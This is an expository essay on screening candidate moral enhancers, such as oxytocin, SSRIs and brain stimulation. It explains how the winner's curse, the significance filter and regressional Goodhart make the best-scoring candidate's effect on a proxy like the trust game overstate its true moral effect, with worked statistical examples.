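# Winner's Curse and Regressional Goodhart in Screening Candidate Moral Enhancers

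## Moral enhancers and how they are tested

A moral enhancer is an intervention that people use, or hope to use, to improve someone's moral motives, judgement or conduct. The term covers drugs, electrical and magnetic stimulation of the brain, and psychological exercises, but most philosophical writing is about the biomedical kind, called moral bioenhancement. *Moral enhancement*, by Forsberg and Douglas, gives as examples drugs that diminish aggression, suppress implicit racial biases or amplify empathy. No drug is generally accepted as a moral enhancer, and the experimental literature is scattered. Researchers typically give an intervention to a few dozen people, have them play a game for money or take a test, and compare them with people who did not get the intervention. Anyone who picks the best results will tend to overestimate them. Some of the apparent gain is luck, and statisticians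 call the resulting bias the winner's curse. Some is a gain on the game or test that has no moral worth, which is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people select on it.

### Why some philosophers want them

The most dramatic argument for moral bioenhancement concerns human survival. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that human moral psychology is poorly matched to modern technology because it evolved in societies small enough for everybody to know each other, with tools that affected only the immediate surroundings. Nuclear weapons gave a few states the power to destroy the world, and Persson and Savulescu expect biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism to give similar power to many more people, perhaps millions, this century. They also argue that harming is easier than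 helping. Most people with a car could kill several pedestrians today by driving into a crowd, but hardly any of them will have the chance to save as many today. A tiny malevolent minority could therefore cause what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on the planet impossible forever. They doubt that moral education will prevent this, and want research into biological ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. In a later paper, *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, they present biological enhancement as part of a wider effort that also needs cultural and social measures.

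The philosopher John Harris disagrees. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* he points out that education and public disapproval have already reduced racism dramatically over the last hundred years. He also doubts that any biological intervention could be precise enough to remove the bad aversions and leave the good ones alone. This second doubt is partly empirical, so experiments could in principle help to settle it. But the catastrophe argument sets a very high bar, because it calls for an intervention that would stop a bioterrorist, which is far more than a nasal spray that makes students in a laboratory a little more generous to strangers.

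Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, uses a much less demanding definition. A person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that one can reasonably expect to leave her with better motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had. Moral theories disagree about which motives are good, so he looks for a change that all the plausible ones could welcome. He proposes weakening "counter-moral emotions", which are bad motives in themselves or interfere with good ones. His examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse towards violent aggression. Either can impair reasoning and reduce sympathy, so philosophers who prioritise reason and those who prioritise feeling both have grounds to want less of it. He allows that impulsive aggression may be what the situation requires of a bystander who sees one person attack another in the street, and that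 extra sympathy is no improvement in someone whom sympathy already overwhelms.

### Goal and proxy

The *goal* is the moral improvement that someone wants. Experimenters cannot measure it directly, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as the amount of money a volunteer hands over in a game. Each intervention they test is a *candidate*.

Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, found virtually no consensus on any aspect of the subject after more than a decade of debate, including on what would count as a moral enhancement. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review, reports a dispute that bears directly on experiments: several philosophers question whether better behaviour is enough, or whether a person's moral reasoning, insight and will must change too. More of a good trait may also not be better. Critics cited by Kudlek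 note that terrorists can be altruistic and empathetic in their devotion to a cause. Brian Earp and colleagues, in a proposal Kudlek also discusses, therefore locate the improvement in knowing when empathy is the right response, and in being able to feel it or hold it back accordingly. A test that always scores more empathy as better cannot detect this ability.

One can do the statistics without settling which account of the goal is right, because the proxy will only partly match the goal under any of them.

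### The candidates

In *Moral enhancement meets normative and empirical reality*, Dubljević and Racine (2017) reviewed four types of drug and three types of brain stimulation that researchers had already used in humans. The table, based on NC State University's summary of the review, gives the reason for interest in each and the main problem they found.

| Candidate | Reason for interest | Problem |
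|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding | Promotes trust | Only towards the in-group; can reduce cooperation with outsiders |
| SSRIs, a class of antidepressant | Make people less aggressive | Serious side effects, including a higher risk of suicide |
| Amphetamines | Might strengthen the motivation to act | Boost motivation for all behaviour, moral or not; risk of addiction |
| Beta blockers, a blood-pressure drug | Decrease implicit racist responses | Blunt all emotional response |
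| Transcranial magnetic stimulation (magnetic pulses through the skull) | Changes responses to moral dilemmas | Physical side effects; doubtful that the change is an improvement |
| Transcranial direct current stimulation (a weak current through the scalp) | Makes people's judgements more utilitarian | The same two problems |
| Deep brain stimulation (electrodes that surgeons implant) | Might strengthen motivation | No evidence of any effect on moral behaviour |

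The reviewers concluded that moral enhancement is not feasible in the near future, because the available techniques have no morally enhancing effects or have harmful ones. Dubljević called them "blunt instruments". Only deep brain stimulation was rejected for having no effect at all. Most of the other techniques do change something, but the reviewers judged the changes too broad, too dangerous, or not clearly a moral gain. They mostly object, then, to the gap between the proxy and the goal. This is a separate question from whether the effects on the proxy were as large as they appeared in the original experiments.

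The list of candidates has kept growing. Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026) report in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* that people made more altruistic choices when the researchers strengthened the synchrony of fast brain rhythms between frontal and parietal regions. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments about these drugs.

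Psychological candidates have mixed results too. Gloster, Rinner and Meyer (2020), in *Increasing prosocial behavior and decreasing selfishness in the lab and everyday life*, randomly assigned couples to a 15-minute exercise and found 28% more prosocial and 35% less selfish behaviour in games a week later. *A Randomized Placebo-Controlled Study on the Effectiveness of the "Three Good Things for Others" Intervention* found that another exercise improved people's feelings but did not change their prosocial behaviour.

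### What happens in a trial

In a typical trial, researchers recruit perhaps sixty volunteers and randomly assign thirty to the candidate and thirty to a placebo, which looks the same but lacks the active ingredient. Because assignment is random, any differences between the groups before treatment are due to chance. For a drug, the placebo might be a nasal spray with everything in it except the hormone. For brain stimulation, it is a sham session. In *Transcranial electrical stimulation modulates emotional experience and metabolites in the prefrontal cortex in a donation task*, for instance, one group received current for 20 minutes in each of five sessions and the sham group for one minute, while both made decisions about charitable donations. All participants do the same task during or after the treatment, and the researchers compare the two groups' average results.

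The task is often an economic game. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money between herself and a second player, who has no say. The trust game has two moves, and Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015), in *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, describe a common version:

1. Two players who do not talk to each other, an investor and a trustee, each start with 12 units of money.
2. The investor sends the trustee any amount from 0 to 12.
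3. The experimenter triples that amount. If the investor sends 8, the trustee receives 24 and now holds 36.
4. The trustee sends back any amount, from nothing to all 36, and keeps the rest.

If the trustee returns 16 in this example, both players finish with 20, which is 8 more than each started with. But the trustee doesn't have to return anything. A purely selfish trustee would keep all 36, and an investor who expected that would send nothing, so both would stay at 12. In practice, many investors send money and trustees usually send a good deal back. Experimenters measure trust by the amount the investor sends and trustworthiness by the amount the trustee returns.

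The game has merits as a proxy. Players usually win or lose actual money, and many laboratories use nearly the same rules, so researchers can compare their results, which is rare in this field. But the results are ambiguous, because someone may send more either because she trusts her partner more or because she minds financial risk less. Nave and colleagues describe the usual check, a "risk game" in which the investor faces the same choice but a chance process, such as a fifty-fifty gamble, replaces the trustee. This check separates trust from tolerance for risk, but it cannot show that more trust is morally better, which it isn't when someone trusts a cheat with her savings.

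### Effect size, standard error and significance

Suppose the placebo group sends 6 units on average and the treated group sends 7.5. To judge whether the 1.5-unit difference is large relative to how much people normally vary, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of one person from the group's average. If the standard deviation is 3 units, the *effect size*, written *d*, is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. At 0.5, the average treated person sends more than about 69% of people in the placebo group do, if the amounts follow a bell curve.

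This 0.5 is only an estimate. Another sixty volunteers would have given a different number, because chance would have put different people in each group. The *standard error* is the typical size of that chance error. For two groups of *n* people each and a modest effect, it is close to √(2/*n*). With 30 per group it is √(2/30), or about 0.26, so the estimate will land within 0.26 of the true effect about two times in three. Because of the square root, halving the error to 0.13 takes four times as many people, or 120 per group.

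By the usual convention, a result is *statistically significant* if a candidate with no effect would produce an estimate at least that far from zero, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. In practice, the estimate has to be at least about twice its standard error. The example narrowly fails, since 0.5 / 0.26 is a little over 1.9. It would have passed if the treated group had sent 7.6 units on average instead of 7.5. Passing does not show that the effect is large or important, or that the proxy tracks the goal. About one in forty candidates with no effect will also pass and look beneficial.

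Small trials also miss real effects. If a candidate's true effect is 0.2, a trial with 30 people per group has only about a 12% chance of a significant result.

### Screens, planned and unplanned

A *screen* is any process that tests several candidates and carries forward those that score best. In behavioural science, the planned form is the megastudy. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines this as a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time, in one large sample, against the same objective outcome. Researchers also use "megastudy" for large online experiments.

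Some planned screens have tested interventions that come close to moral enhancement. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014) held a contest among 17 short psychological interventions against racial bias, one of Douglas's two targets. The proxy was the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much faster people sort faces and words when white faces share a key with good words than when black faces do. The contest ran over four studies with 17,021 participants, an average of roughly 250 to 390 per condition, and teams could revise their entries between studies. Eight interventions reduced the bias measured by the test, but none consistently changed the racial preferences people reported.

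Two years later, the group tested eight real interventions and one sham on 6,321 participants in *Reducing implicit racial preferences: II* (2016). All nine, including the sham, lowered test scores immediately, but none still had an effect after a delay of several hours to several days. *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*, a reanalysis of part of the data, found that the averages for whole campuses returned to their old levels, but individuals did not return to their own earlier scores. Both results are discouraging for the hope that the winners of the first contest had made people less prejudiced.

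In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) screened 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money and then reported their earnings, on which they owed 35% tax. They could lie without repercussions (Young, British Psychological Society). Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best of them nearly halved evasion. Zickfeld and colleagues had also asked experts and laypeople to predict the most effective oaths, and both groups failed. So it seems hard to replace screening with judgement alone.

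Nobody appears to have run a planned screen of this kind for drugs or brain stimulation, but the published literature works as an unplanned one. Laboratories try different candidates, mostly in small samples. Journals publish the striking results, newspapers report them, and other teams follow them up, while many of the dull results are not pursued. Nave and colleagues warn that scientific excitement about oxytocin could have led to the overpublication of surprising findings that later turn out weaker. After the first reports linking the hormone to trust, researchers proposed it for couples therapy, and online retailers began selling a spray that supposedly enhances trust.

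An unplanned screen is harder to interpret than a planned one. Lai's group reported all 17 entries, so readers know how many entries the winners were selected from. In the literature on drugs and brain stimulation, nobody knows how many trials went unpublished.

A candidate might stand out from that literature with a *d* of 0.6 on the trust game, from 30 people per group. Some of that effect is probably luck. Some may be a real increase in the money people send, but one caused by a greater appetite for risk, which is not moral improvement. How much of a top-scoring candidate's measured effect should we expect to be moral improvement?

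## The winner's curse: why the best result in a screen is too high

Suppose the trust game were a perfect proxy, so that every extra unit of money people sent was a unit of moral improvement. The best result in a screen would still be too high on average, because luck partly determines which candidate ranks first.

### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the problem in 1971. They wanted to explain why the industry had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, which by their reckoning had paid off at "something less than the local credit union". Thaler (1988) retells their argument in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, but none knows how much oil it holds. Their experts' estimates are right on average, but some are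 far too high and others far too low. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner is often the one whose experts overestimated the most. The problem grows with the number of rivals.

*On Competitive Bidding* later supported their hypothesis with a mathematical model and showed that it holds much more generally. The effect is also easy to produce in a classroom. Thaler describes how Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned $8 jars of coins and paper clips to business students. The students' average guess at the value was only $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01.

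It is less clear that the oil companies failed to allow for the curse. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen, whose figures Thaler reports, calculated that companies lost an average of $192,128 on each of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969. But Porter and co-authors, in a later study of offshore leases from nearly the same years, found that bidders knew about the curse and bid largely as theory predicts for people who allow for it. A company can protect its profits by bidding well below its experts' estimate, but the estimate is still too high on the tracts the company wins. Nobody bids in a screen of moral enhancers, and researchers publish the raw estimate, so the bias in the estimate is what matters here.

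Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the same overestimation occurs in any decision in which someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option will be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. The arithmetic is the same whether many companies estimate the value of one tract in an auction or researchers estimate each of many candidates once in a screen.

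### Why the highest of several unbiased estimates is biased

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with three options that are all worth exactly zero, an example quoted on the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page. Each estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard error of one. Any single estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The highest is usually positive because it falls below zero only when all three estimates do, which happens one time in eight. With 20 worthless options, all the estimates fall below zero about once in a million screens.

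*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains that estimation errors raise a maximum more than they lower it. Overestimating any option can push it to the top and raise the maximum, but underestimating the leading option lowers the maximum less, because another option takes its place. The highest estimate is therefore, on average, at least as large as the highest true value, whatever the options are worth.

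The bias depends on the number of candidates and the standard error. The table gives the average highest estimate when all the candidates have no effect, first in standard errors and then as an effect size for trials with 30 people per group.

| Worthless candidates | Highest estimate, in standard errors | Highest estimate, as *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.40 |
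| 20 | 1.87 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.65 |

So a laboratory that tested 20 useless nasal sprays in this way would typically measure an effect of about 0.48 for the best one, which is close to a moderate effect. Larger trials make the problem much smaller. With groups as large as those in Lai's contest to reduce implicit bias, the best of 17 useless entries would have shown an effect of only about 0.13 to 0.16.

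When the options differ in value, luck has less effect on which one wins, and the curse weakens. Smith and Winkler simulated this with three options whose true values were evenly spaced, and later corrected some of their numbers (Smith and Winkler 2007). With the options one standard error apart, the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard errors on average, not 0.22 as first published. With the options two standard errors apart, the shortfall is 0.21, not 0.05. They had correctly reported that the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time at one standard error apart and 92% at two.

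The wrong numbers are almost exactly what one gets by comparing the winning estimate with the value of the best option available, instead of the value of the option actually chosen. Berman and colleagues define the *selective* winner's curse as the winning estimate minus the true value of the chosen treatment, and the *global* winner's curse as the winning estimate minus the true value of the best treatment. The selective curse is larger by the *regret*, which is the value lost by failing to choose the best treatment. In Smith and Winkler's example, with options one standard error apart, the regret is 0.54 − 0.22, or 0.32.

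Deciding whether a drug's benefit justifies its side effects requires knowing what that particular drug does, so "winner's curse" will mean the selective version from here on.

### Twenty candidates, thirty people per group

Suppose a screen tests 20 candidates, each in its own trial with 30 people per group, for a total of 1,200 people. The standard error of each estimate is 0.26. If the true effects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15, most candidates do very little, a few do some harm, and about two have a true effect above 0.2.

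Each estimate is a true effect plus a chance error. The errors are unrelated to the true effects, so the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

- variance of the true effects: 0.15² = 0.0225
- variance of the errors: 2/30 = 0.0667
- variance of the estimates: 0.0225 + 0.0667 = 0.0892

The standard deviation of the estimates is the square root of 0.0892, or about 0.30, which is twice that of the true effects. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, as in the table, so the top estimate averages 1.87 × 0.30, or about 0.56.

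How much of this is real depends on the *signal share*, the share of the variance among the estimates that comes from real differences between candidates. Here it is 0.0225 / 0.0892, or 0.25. The signal share is also the slope of the line that best predicts a candidate's true effect from its estimate. A slope of this kind is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the predictor. The covariance of the true effect and the estimate is just the variance of the true effects, since the error contributes nothing to it, and dividing by the variance of the estimates gives the signal share. van Zwet and Cator (2021), in *The significance filter, the winner's curse and the need to shrink*, state the result for bell curves centred on zero:

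average true effect, given the estimate = signal share × estimate

This relation still holds when we pick the highest estimate, because the choice depends only on the estimates. The winner's true effect therefore averages 0.25 × 0.56, or 0.14. The estimate is four times that average because the signal share is one quarter.

The best of the 20 candidates has a true effect of 1.87 × 0.15 on average, or 0.28, so the screen's winner has half the true effect of the best candidate. In Berman and colleagues' terms, the selective curse is 0.42, the global curse is 0.28 and the regret is 0.14. It would be a mistake to take the winner's estimate as its true effect, but choosing the winner was still sensible. A candidate picked at random would have had an average effect of zero, and Berman and colleagues found in their simulations that choosing by the raw estimates kept regret lowest.

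With more people in each trial, the estimate falls and the truth rises:

| People per group | Standard error | Signal share | Top estimate | Its true effect | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 4.0 times |
| 120 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 1.7 times |
| 300 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 1.1 times |

With 300 participants per group, or 12,000 in total, the winner's estimated effect is 0.32 and its true effect is 0.25, close to the 0.28 that a perfect screen would find. The large screen looks less successful to anyone who skims the results, because the small screen's winner had an estimated effect of 0.56.

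Screening more candidates finds a better one but overstates its effect by more. With 100 candidates and 30 people per group, the top candidate's estimated effect rises to 0.75 and its true effect to 0.19, so the overstatement grows from 0.42 to 0.56. The estimate is still four times the true effect.

If the assumptions about the true effects are right, a candidate with an observed *d* of 0.6 from 30 people per group has an expected true effect of about 0.15, which is 0.6 multiplied by the signal share of 0.25. This holds whether the candidate beat five others or five hundred, because the number of candidates affects only how likely a result of 0.6 is to appear. That helps with the published literature on drugs and brain stimulation, where nobody knows how many candidates were tested.

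The answer depends on the assumed spread of the true effects, which nobody has measured for moral enhancers. With 20 candidates and 30 people per group, as before, a spread of 0.05 would give an average top estimate of 0.49 and an average true effect of 0.02 for the winner. A spread of 0.30 would give 0.74 and 0.42. The two top estimates are fairly close, and a single screen's top estimate can easily land 0.15 above or below its average, so one result would hardly show whether the winner is useless or has a nearly moderate effect.

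The assumption that the true effects average zero also matters. If the candidates were well chosen and their true effects averaged 0.1, the top candidate's estimate would be 0.66 and its true effect 0.24. The estimate would still be 0.42 too high, but less than three times the true effect.

In an unplanned screen the trials also differ in size, so the candidate with the highest estimate may not be the most promising. Suppose one candidate scored 0.6 with 20 people per group and another scored 0.3 with 200. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, the signal shares are 0.18 and 0.69, and the expected true effects are 0.11 and 0.21. The second candidate is probably better, despite scoring half as high. Ranking by raw effect size favours small trials because their estimates vary more.

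### The significance filter

Researchers seldom just pick the highest result; they usually check first whether a result is statistically significant. This limits how often a useless candidate gets through, but it makes the estimates for the candidates that pass less accurate, so it protects against chance less than many people suppose.

With a standard error of 0.26, an estimate has to reach about 0.51 to count as significant. If a candidate's true effect is 0.15, an accurate estimate would not be significant, and any significant positive estimate would be more than three times the true effect. On average, those significant estimates would be about 0.62, or four times the true effect.

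Such a find is also rare, because the trial's *power*, the probability that it gives a significant result when the effect is real, is about 9%. About one in sixteen of these significant results will have the wrong sign, so that a candidate that makes people slightly more trusting appears to make them much less trusting. The usual 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, contains the true effect of 0.15 in only about two-thirds of the significant results.

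With 300 people per group, the significance threshold drops to 0.16 and the power rises to 45%. The significant estimates then average 0.22, about 50% above the true effect.

van Zwet and Cator call the habit of looking only at significant results the "significance filter", and they proved what others had shown by simulation: the overstatement gets worse as power falls. Their proof also shows that a stricter threshold increases the bias. To cut down on false findings, some statisticians have proposed requiring results that would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time, instead of 5%. With 30 people per group that would put the bar at 0.72, and a true effect of 0.15 could pass only with an estimate nearly five times too high. The stricter rule would still let fewer useless candidates through, so it isn't pointless, but it does nothing for the accuracy of the numbers.

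At very low power the distortion is extreme. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) repeats Gelman and Carlin's example of a study with 6% power, where significant results were on average 9.7 times the true effect and 24% of them had the wrong sign. A trial with 30 people per group, testing a moral enhancer with a true effect of about 0.06, would have similar power and similar distortion.

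### How large the overstatement is in practice

Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, showed how to estimate the typical overstatement across a whole field, even though the true effect of each treatment is unknown. They collected 23,551 randomised trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a collection of reviews of medical evidence, and divided each trial's main estimate by its standard error. The result is the true effect in standard errors plus a chance error whose standard deviation is always one. Because they knew how much of the spread in these ratios came from chance, they could subtract it to recover the spread of the true effects in standard errors. This is the same reasoning as for the signal share, except that they estimated the real differences from data.

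The median power was 13%, and about 88% of the trials had less than the 80% that researchers usually aim for. They do not think most researchers miscalculated. A team normally plans for 80% power to detect an effect that would matter to patients, but many treatments turn out to have smaller effects. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025), a reanalysis of the same database, also estimated that only 10 to 11% of trials had at least 80% power.

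van Zwet, Schwab and Senn give two figures for the overstatement. A trial that only just reaches significance typically overstates its effect by a factor of 1.7. A trial with the median power that reaches significance overstates it about threefold. The second figure is higher because it describes trials already known to be weak, while a just-significant result may also come from a trial with decent power. Both are milder than the fourfold overstatement in the running example, and the reason is the mix of trials. In their model, about a third of the Cochrane trials have true effects with a typical size of 0.61 standard errors, and the rest have larger ones. The running example has 0.15 / 0.26, or 0.58. A small screen of moral enhancers, on these assumptions, resembles the least informative third of medical research.

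van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, used the same trials and the same model to make a table for readers of medical journals. It goes by the p-value, the probability that has to be 5% or less for a result to count as significant. Some of the rows are as follows.

| p-value | Median overstatement | Effect has the right sign | Identical trial would be significant, same direction |
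|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 times | 91% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 times | 95% | 37% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 times | 99% | 58% |
| below 0.001 | 1.16 times | 100% | 86% |

The overstatement is already large for trials with p-values between 0.1 and 0.5, so the 0.05 threshold has no special role in it. The table also shows that a typical significant trial in medicine gets the direction of the effect right, even though it overstates the size. Results with very small p-values are nearly accurate, because some medical treatments work very well and a strong result often comes from one of them. A simple bell curve like the one in the running example leaves little room for such treatments, so if a few moral enhancers had large effects, it would lead us to underestimate the effect behind a very strong result.

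The Cochrane figures come from medicine, and their authors warn against carrying the numbers over to other fields. Education is closer to moral enhancement, since its trials test programmes meant to change what people can do. England's Education Endowment Foundation pays for trials of teaching programmes and retests those that look promising. Sims, Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying "Promising Trials Bias" in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education*, examined 22 of its promising trials. In practice, they found, the foundation seemed to treat a p-value below about 0.11 as promising. They then calculated how far results that pass this filter would overstate the truth, under three different assumptions about the true effect:

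- Published trials of similar programmes, which they could find for only 8 of the 22, implied an overstatement of 1.52 times.
- Median effects from a review of 750 education trials implied 3.08 times.
- Average effects from a similar American funder implied 5.55 times. The American funder publishes all its results, and Sims and colleagues consider this the most reasonable of the three benchmarks.

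The true overstatement is probably between the lowest and highest estimates. The lowest relies partly on published trials whose results may themselves be overstated, which would make the promising programmes' results look more accurate than they are. The highest assumes that every promising programme has the average effect of its subject area. But programmes that pass a filter are better than average, just as the winner in the running example has a true effect of 0.14 when the average is zero, so this assumption sets their true effects too low and makes the estimated overstatement too large.

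These trials are much more precise than a typical laboratory study of a moral enhancer. According to Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, the median 95% confidence interval in large education trials on both sides of the Atlantic is 0.24 standard deviations wide, and the English trials did not become appreciably more precise up to 2025. With 30 people per group, the interval is about 1.0 standard deviations wide. Overstatement depends on the interval's width relative to the effects. In education the interval is 2.4 times the typical effect, enough to cause serious overstatement. In the running example it is nearly seven times the spread of the true effects.

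### Publication bias, p-hacking and regression to the mean

The winner's curse occurs even when every result is published, so it differs from *publication bias*, which arises when dull results stay unpublished. In the running example, the top estimate would be four times too high even if all 20 teams published everything. Publication bias also distorts the average. The average of all 20 estimates is close to the true average of zero, but if journals print only the significant positive results, about one candidate per screen appears in print. The estimates for these candidates average 0.63, while their true effects average 0.16. A reader who averaged the published estimates would wrongly conclude that moral enhancers work rather well.

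Traces of this are visible in medicine. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from Medline, an index of medical journals, and found a striking shortage of estimates within two standard errors of zero. The Cochrane trials show no such gap, but van Zwet, Schwab and Senn think some publication bias probably remains. If so, true power is even lower and the overstatement even greater.

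In *p-hacking*, the selection happens inside a single trial. A team might measure the amount sent, the amount returned, a donation, a questionnaire and a reaction time, and report whichever came out best. If the five measures are independent and the candidate does nothing, the chance of at least one significant improvement rises from 2.5% to about 12%, and the best of the five averages 0.30 with 30 people per group. The trial is then a small screen of measures instead of candidates, and readers see only the best result. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link*, blames "forking paths", the many choices of analysis that researchers make along the way, and argues that random assignment leads people to overlook them. P-hacking also undermines the calculation with the signal share, because it biases estimates that the calculation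 assumes are unbiased before anyone compares the candidates.

The winner's curse is one case of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones when a measurement contains chance error. The worst candidate in the running screen would score about −0.56, but its true effect would average −0.14, so researchers would tend to underestimate it. Regression to the mean also affects individual people. If a team recruited the least generous students it could find, gave them all a pill and tested them again, they would probably appear to improve even if the pill did nothing. A randomly assigned placebo group removes this error, because its members regress just as much. It does not remove the winner's curse, which arises from comparing the results of several trials, even if each trial was fair.

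An intervention that looks promising in a screen should be expected to do worse in later studies, even if nothing has changed. When this happens, researchers often look for a practical reason, and they may be right. In education, Sims and colleagues note, they almost always blame the difficulty of delivering a programme faithfully on a larger scale. For a drug, they might point to a different dose or population. If researchers use the inflated estimate to plan the next study, that study will be too small. A team that believed the running example's 0.56 would recruit about 50 people per group for 80% power. If the true effect is 0.14, the actual power is about 11%, and the follow-up will most likely fail. A fair test would need about 800 people per group.

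## Regressional Goodhart: when the measure is also imperfect

Suppose someone runs the fair test, with 800 people per group, and confirms that the winning candidate raises the amount people send in the trust game by 0.14 standard deviations. Luck now explains very little of the result. But the goal was moral improvement, and the candidate may have worked partly by making people careless with money. The calculations so far ignored this problem because they treated the trust game as a perfect proxy.

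### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone tries to use them for control. People now usually quote a looser version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI, gives two examples. If a regulator requires banks to hold capital reserves of 3% under some exact definition, accountants will rearrange balance sheets to meet the definition, and the figure becomes a worse guide to a bank's stability. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which encouraged them to write longer programs.

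In both examples people game the measure. A pill does not try to look good in a trust game, so the law may seem to have no bearing on a screen of drugs. But the link between measure and goal can also fail when nobody cheats. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, expand an earlier list of Garrabrant's and separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the gap between proxy and goal.
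- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy into a region where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the proxy, as people in colonial India supposedly did when they bred cobras to claim the reward for dead ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the simplest of the four kinds and the most fundamental, because nobody can avoid it by switching to a different measure. Any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the highest scores. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player in a league is seldom the tallest.

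### Proxy equals goal plus noise

Manheim and Garrabrant write the regressional case as a sum:

proxy = goal + noise

In a screen, each term is an effect of a candidate. A nasal spray might raise the amount people send by making them fairer, more tolerant of risk, or keener to please the experimenter, and only the first is a moral gain. The other two are "noise" in the sense that nobody wants them, but they are real effects of the spray and will recur whenever someone repeats the trial.

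If the goal and the noise are unrelated and both follow bell curves, the best guess about the goal at a given proxy score is:

expected goal = average goal + [variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of noise)] × (proxy − average proxy)

The fraction in brackets works like the signal share, with unwanted effects in place of chance errors. If moral effects and unwanted effects vary equally across candidates, the fraction is one half. A candidate that scores 0.30 above average on the proxy then has an expected moral effect 0.15 above average.

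Unwanted effects may well be related to moral ones, however. A drug that calms people might reduce both their aggression and their willingness to gamble, which would push the amount they send in opposite directions. A more general formula copes with this by using *proxy validity*, written *r*, which is the correlation, across interventions, between the effect on the proxy and the effect on the goal:

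expected goal = average goal + *r* × (spread of goal / spread of proxy) × (proxy − average proxy)

"Spread" means the standard deviation of the effects across candidates. If *r* is 1 and the spreads are equal, the proxy is as good as the goal. If *r* is 0, the score carries no information about the goal, so the best guess for every candidate is the average. If *r* is negative, the candidate with the highest score is probably worse than average.

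### What remains of the winner's 0.56

A trial's estimate contains chance errors too, so it has three parts:

estimated effect = moral effect + effect on the proxy alone + sampling error

In the running example, with 20 candidates and 30 people per group, the winner's estimate averages 0.56 and its true effect on the money sent averages 0.14. Suppose that *r* is 0.4 and that moral and proxy effects both have an average of zero and a spread of 0.15. The winner's expected moral effect is then 0.4 × 0.14, or about 0.06. Another 0.08 of the estimate is a true effect on the proxy alone, and the remaining 0.42 is luck. The estimate is about ten times the expected moral effect, with a factor of four due to the winner's curse and a factor of 2.5 due to the imperfect proxy.

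The table shows how the three parts change with the size of the trials.

| People per group | Top estimate | Moral effect | Effect on the proxy alone | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 120 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Infinitely many | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0 |

Larger trials remove only the sampling error. The selected candidate's effect on the proxy alone doubles, because a more precise trial is better at finding the candidate that moves the most money, for whatever reason. The moral effect also grows, but it levels off at 0.11. A screen that measured the goal itself without error would find a candidate with a moral effect of 0.28, so even infinite samples on this proxy achieve only 40% of that effect. In this example, a better game that doubled *r* to 0.8 would also give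 a moral effect of 0.11, with the same 30 people per group.

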